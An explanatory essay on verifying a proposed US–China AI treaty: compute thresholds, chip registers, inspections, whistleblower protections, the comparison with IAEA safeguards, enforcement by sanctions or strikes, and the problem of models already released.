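If each chip uses 1.4 kW, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site draws about 40 MW, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Such a site needs a large building and a high-capacity power connection, so it is hard to hide.

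But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. On past trends, the compute needed for a given ability falls to about a third each year. After three years it would have fallen by a factor of about 27, and training an equally capable model would take only about 1,100 chips.

| Training run of 100 days | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP today | 29,000 | 40 MW |
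| The same ability after three years | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit | 290 | 0.4 MW |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Compute is attractive to count because its power draw is visible, but this visibility therefore helps to enforce a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and does little to enforce one of 10²⁴.

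This is why the MIRI draft also regulates small groups of chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s working in a fast, less precise number format would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, however, the cluster limit would have to fall to

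16/27 ≈ 0.6 of a chip

after three years to give the same protection. Inspectors would have to start monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both doubtful in practice and morally undesirable.

Scher and colleagues propose banning research that would make training general-purpose models much more efficient, though they admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. Without the ban, the limit on training compute would have to fall every year or it would protect less and less. But the ban would be the hardest part of the treaty to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. The transformer, a single model design, cut the compute needed for training about sevenfold. A few people with little equipment could find another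 such idea, so the ban would probably slow these discoveries without stopping them.

### What inspectors could check

To verify a limit, a government has to confirm what its rival's declared chips are doing and check that the rival has no large hidden stock. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between them, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. If three layers each had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A state that deceived one layer might deceive others the same way, so the real figure would be lower.

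The measures in the two papers differ widely in how soon governments could use them.

| Measure | What it would show | What it could expose | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who holds which chips | A country's total computing power, including its armed forces' | Partly; new chips are easier to trace than old ones |
| Facility declarations | Where large clusters are | Targets for sabotage or attack | Yes, but somebody must check them |
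| Satellite and power data | Large undeclared sites | How well the observer can see | For the largest sites |
| Inspection | Whether the declared chips are present, or switched off | Site security and chip layout | For counting chips, but not for judging their work |
| Records of workloads | Whether chips trained a model, and how large a one | Models, code and customers' data | Not against a determined state |
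| Whistleblower protection | Hidden sites, banned research, false records | Unrelated state and company secrets | Yes, with uncertain results |

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update the list at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, much as New START required notice of missile movements. Inspectors could test a register by sampling. If a country has declared 100,000 chips but 1,000 of them are missing, a random check of 300 finds at least one gap with probability

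1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

Inspecting a sample of registered chips cannot reveal chips that were never registered. To find those, governments would compare manufacturers' sales records with the declarations and look for buyers who had declared nothing.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of undeclared sites a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the executive council must agree to each one by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory, as Russia can block a Security Council investigation of a biological weapons complaint. The draft leaves both countries free to use their own intelligence, so a refusal would at least look suspicious. A rule that let one member start an inspection would be stronger, though both governments might then refuse to sign.

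### Reconstructing what a chip has done

Once inspectors find the chips, they still have to find out what the owners use them for. The same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and satellite images cannot show which they are doing. One method is to record digital fingerprints of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose a short stretch of the training at random, repeat it on a computer that both sides trust, and check that the result matches the recorded fingerprint. They would also compare the total work declared with the amount the chips could have done, judging by their power use.

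This resembles the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material and has the same problem with measurement error. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors can estimate the total only to within 10%, the uncertainty is 10²⁴ FLOP, which equals the largest training run MIRI's draft would permit. Inspectors could use the accounts to detect a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP but might miss one just over the limit.

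Baker and colleagues do not claim to solve that problem. Their methods are meant to verify uses of thousands of chips over several months, while a few hundred chips could break MIRI's limit. Even for large-scale use, they expected in 2025 that a state could get around the technical layers until engineers had made substantial progress developing and testing them. One difficulty is that a country must trust that the maker of the chip or monitoring device has not built in a way to deceive or spy on that country.

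A simpler approach is to restrict the hardware by allowing only slow connections between chips. Training by 2025 methods required chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did, so chips with slow connections could still run a finished model for users but could not easily train a large one together. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing anybody's code. The restriction would stop working if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, so MIRI's draft would also ban research on such methods.

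Secrecy is a serious obstacle where inspectors need records. The draft would require a developer to show inspectors all its training code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP. They could not take copies, but an expert could remember a valuable method after seeing it once. Vaynman and Volpe put technologies of this kind among the worst for arms control. Baker and colleagues hope that sealed devices could analyse the records and report only whether a rule had been broken, much as covers on Russian warheads let inspectors count them without seeing their design. If such devices worked, they would ease the trade-off between openness and secrecy more than any extra right of inspection would.

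Whistleblowers need no new technology. The MIRI draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel any contract that prevented them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. If 200 people work on a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that someone does is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 20 people, it is only 18%. A government would also choose loyal staff and tell most of them little. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed people at dozens of institutes, yet Biopreparat had existed for 16 years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

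### Chips and fissile material

Proposals for an international AI agency often cite the IAEA, and the comparison holds best for production. Enriching uranium and making advanced chips both require rare equipment, and a secret plant for either would be hard to build. Inspectors can count, tag and seal chips as they do containers of uranium. The IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals in place. The bargain could also be similar, since under MIRI's draft only countries that accepted monitoring could buy AI chips.

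The comparison with nuclear material is weaker once the chips are in use. Uranium enriched to 90% is dangerous whatever its owner says it is for, and dust in an enrichment plant can reveal how highly the centrifuges have enriched uranium. A chip used to train a banned model looks exactly like one used to translate documents. The IAEA also knows roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and that amount is fixed by physics. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and the amount falls as algorithms improve.

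Chips are also far more widespread than fissile material, and are found in universities, hospitals and offices as well as data centres. But they fail or become outdated within a few years, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and this would help a treaty in the long run. If a country hid 10,000 chips before signing and could not replace them, its advantage would shrink, so monitoring new production would matter more each year. In the meantime, inspectors would have to verify that discarded chips had been destroyed.

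The largest difference may be timing. IAEA inspectors aim to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. The 29,000 chips that reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would reach 10²⁴, MIRI's limit, in one day. Monthly visits would be almost useless, so the draft requires continuous monitoring and would have chips switched off where inspectors could not verify their use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with large data centres could break out quickly. They considered banning the chips, which would lengthen the warning to perhaps a decade, but rejected the idea because the world would lose the use of existing AI.

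An AI agency that watched only registered data centres could also miss secret ones, as IAEA inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment work before 1991.

### Punishing a violation

The MIRI draft treaty provides for sanctions first and permits sabotage and military strikes on data centres as a last resort. Parties would promise in advance not to retaliate against a strike that met the treaty's conditions. The draft's precedents include the American and Israeli attacks on Iran in June 2025, which destroyed enrichment plants, but inspectors then lost track of the uranium. A strike on a data centre could fail similarly, because the owner can copy a finished model to another site beforehand.

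The threat might work against a small country. Against the United States or China it is hardly credible, since neither is likely to bomb the other's territory and trust a nuclear-armed rival to keep its promise. Sanctions and the end of the treaty would be more believable penalties. With the earlier figures, a loss of 40 and a gain of 10, a 20% chance of detection deters cheating. But if a government thinks that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world, and puts the gain at 1,000, the chance of detection must exceed

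1,000 / (1,000 + 40) ≈ 96%.

Scher and colleagues disagree that cheating would bring any gain, because they think the winner of the race would die along with everyone else. A government that agreed with them would have no reason to run a secret project, and even moderate verification might be enough. The amount of inspection a treaty needs therefore depends heavily on what leaders believe about the danger. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which Alberto quotes, puts him close to the case where 96% is required. Better evidence of the danger might do more to make an agreement possible than better sensors, though it would have to persuade both countries' leaders.

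Leaving the treaty would be harder than leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A party would have to give 12 months' notice instead of three, and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A great power that had decided to leave would probably refuse to do this. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips. These would enforce the rule without a war, but each country could also use them to damage the other's economy, and hackers would have a reason to look for them. Baker and colleagues suggest that any enforcement built into chips should require several parties' approval.

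### Private companies

Private companies own most of the leading AI data centres, whereas governments own most of the world's nuclear weapons material. US precedents for regulating companies make private ownership less of an obstacle. Congress passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American businesses, and the US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Under MIRI's draft, companies could keep their chips and continue selling access to existing models, but they would lose the chance to sell better ones, which many of their investors have paid for.

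Companies would find it difficult to slow down without a law, because each risks losing customers to a competitor that carries on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, the same logic that leads two rivals to build missiles neither wants to pay for. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Amodei warns that some kinds of coordination between companies raise legal difficulties and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

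Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access, and Anthropic had begun doing so by November. Mowshowitz says the companies have not fully kept the promise because they have intellectual property to protect. If an American company withholds secrets from evaluators it has invited in, it will be much more reluctant to show them to Chinese inspectors.

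Critics also worry about the power a treaty would give governments. To enforce the MIRI draft, officials would have to track chips, read training code and follow researchers' careers. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse because it might leave the most powerful technology in the hands of one to ten people. That comparison assumes that superintelligence is close and that its makers could control it. Someone who doubts either assumption has a stronger reason to object to the surveillance.

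### Models already released

A treaty cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, but their draft would limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP. This limit should prevent large improvements but would allow many smaller changes.

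There is a separate dispute over how far governments should restrict future releases. In the summer of 2026, supporters of open models published a letter that praised the tradition of building on existing technology. Anthropic did not sign, but said it had never advocated a ban on open models, according to Willison (2026). Governments could avoid this dispute at first by limiting training, since the limit would apply to open and closed models alike. The dispute would become harder to avoid if a released model turned out to be dangerous, because inspectors cannot monitor every computer that holds a copy.

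Limits on training alone do not cover how existing models are used, and this problem has grown since MIRI published its draft. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running the models then available would not obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that if AI learned to do much of AI research itself, a treaty would also have to control its everyday use, with far more intrusive checks. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had started to improve itself across the industry. He has a commercial interest in people believing AI is powerful, but if he is even partly right, a limit on training alone would already leave a large gap.

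### Starting below a limit

Governments can begin testing verification methods without accepting MIRI's limits. Scher and colleagues describe a possible sequence in which the United States and China first share information about their chips, then notify each other of very large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. A notice could give a run's date and approximate size without revealing the model, just as a missile launch notice does not reveal the warhead. A rival would still learn how fast its competitor was moving, so the two governments might start with notices sent after training had finished.

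The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan for an international slowdown, but its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Amodei's November proposals for American law include "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. A national limit would need to cover only a few companies and would not require foreign inspectors, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

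Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes and having friendly experts try to defeat the monitoring devices. An American company could offer one data centre for a trial and use a model it has already released, so that inspectors could check every step of the record without learning trade secrets. If inspectors could not tell training from ordinary use even with the owner's help, they would have little chance of doing so in a country that was trying to deceive them.
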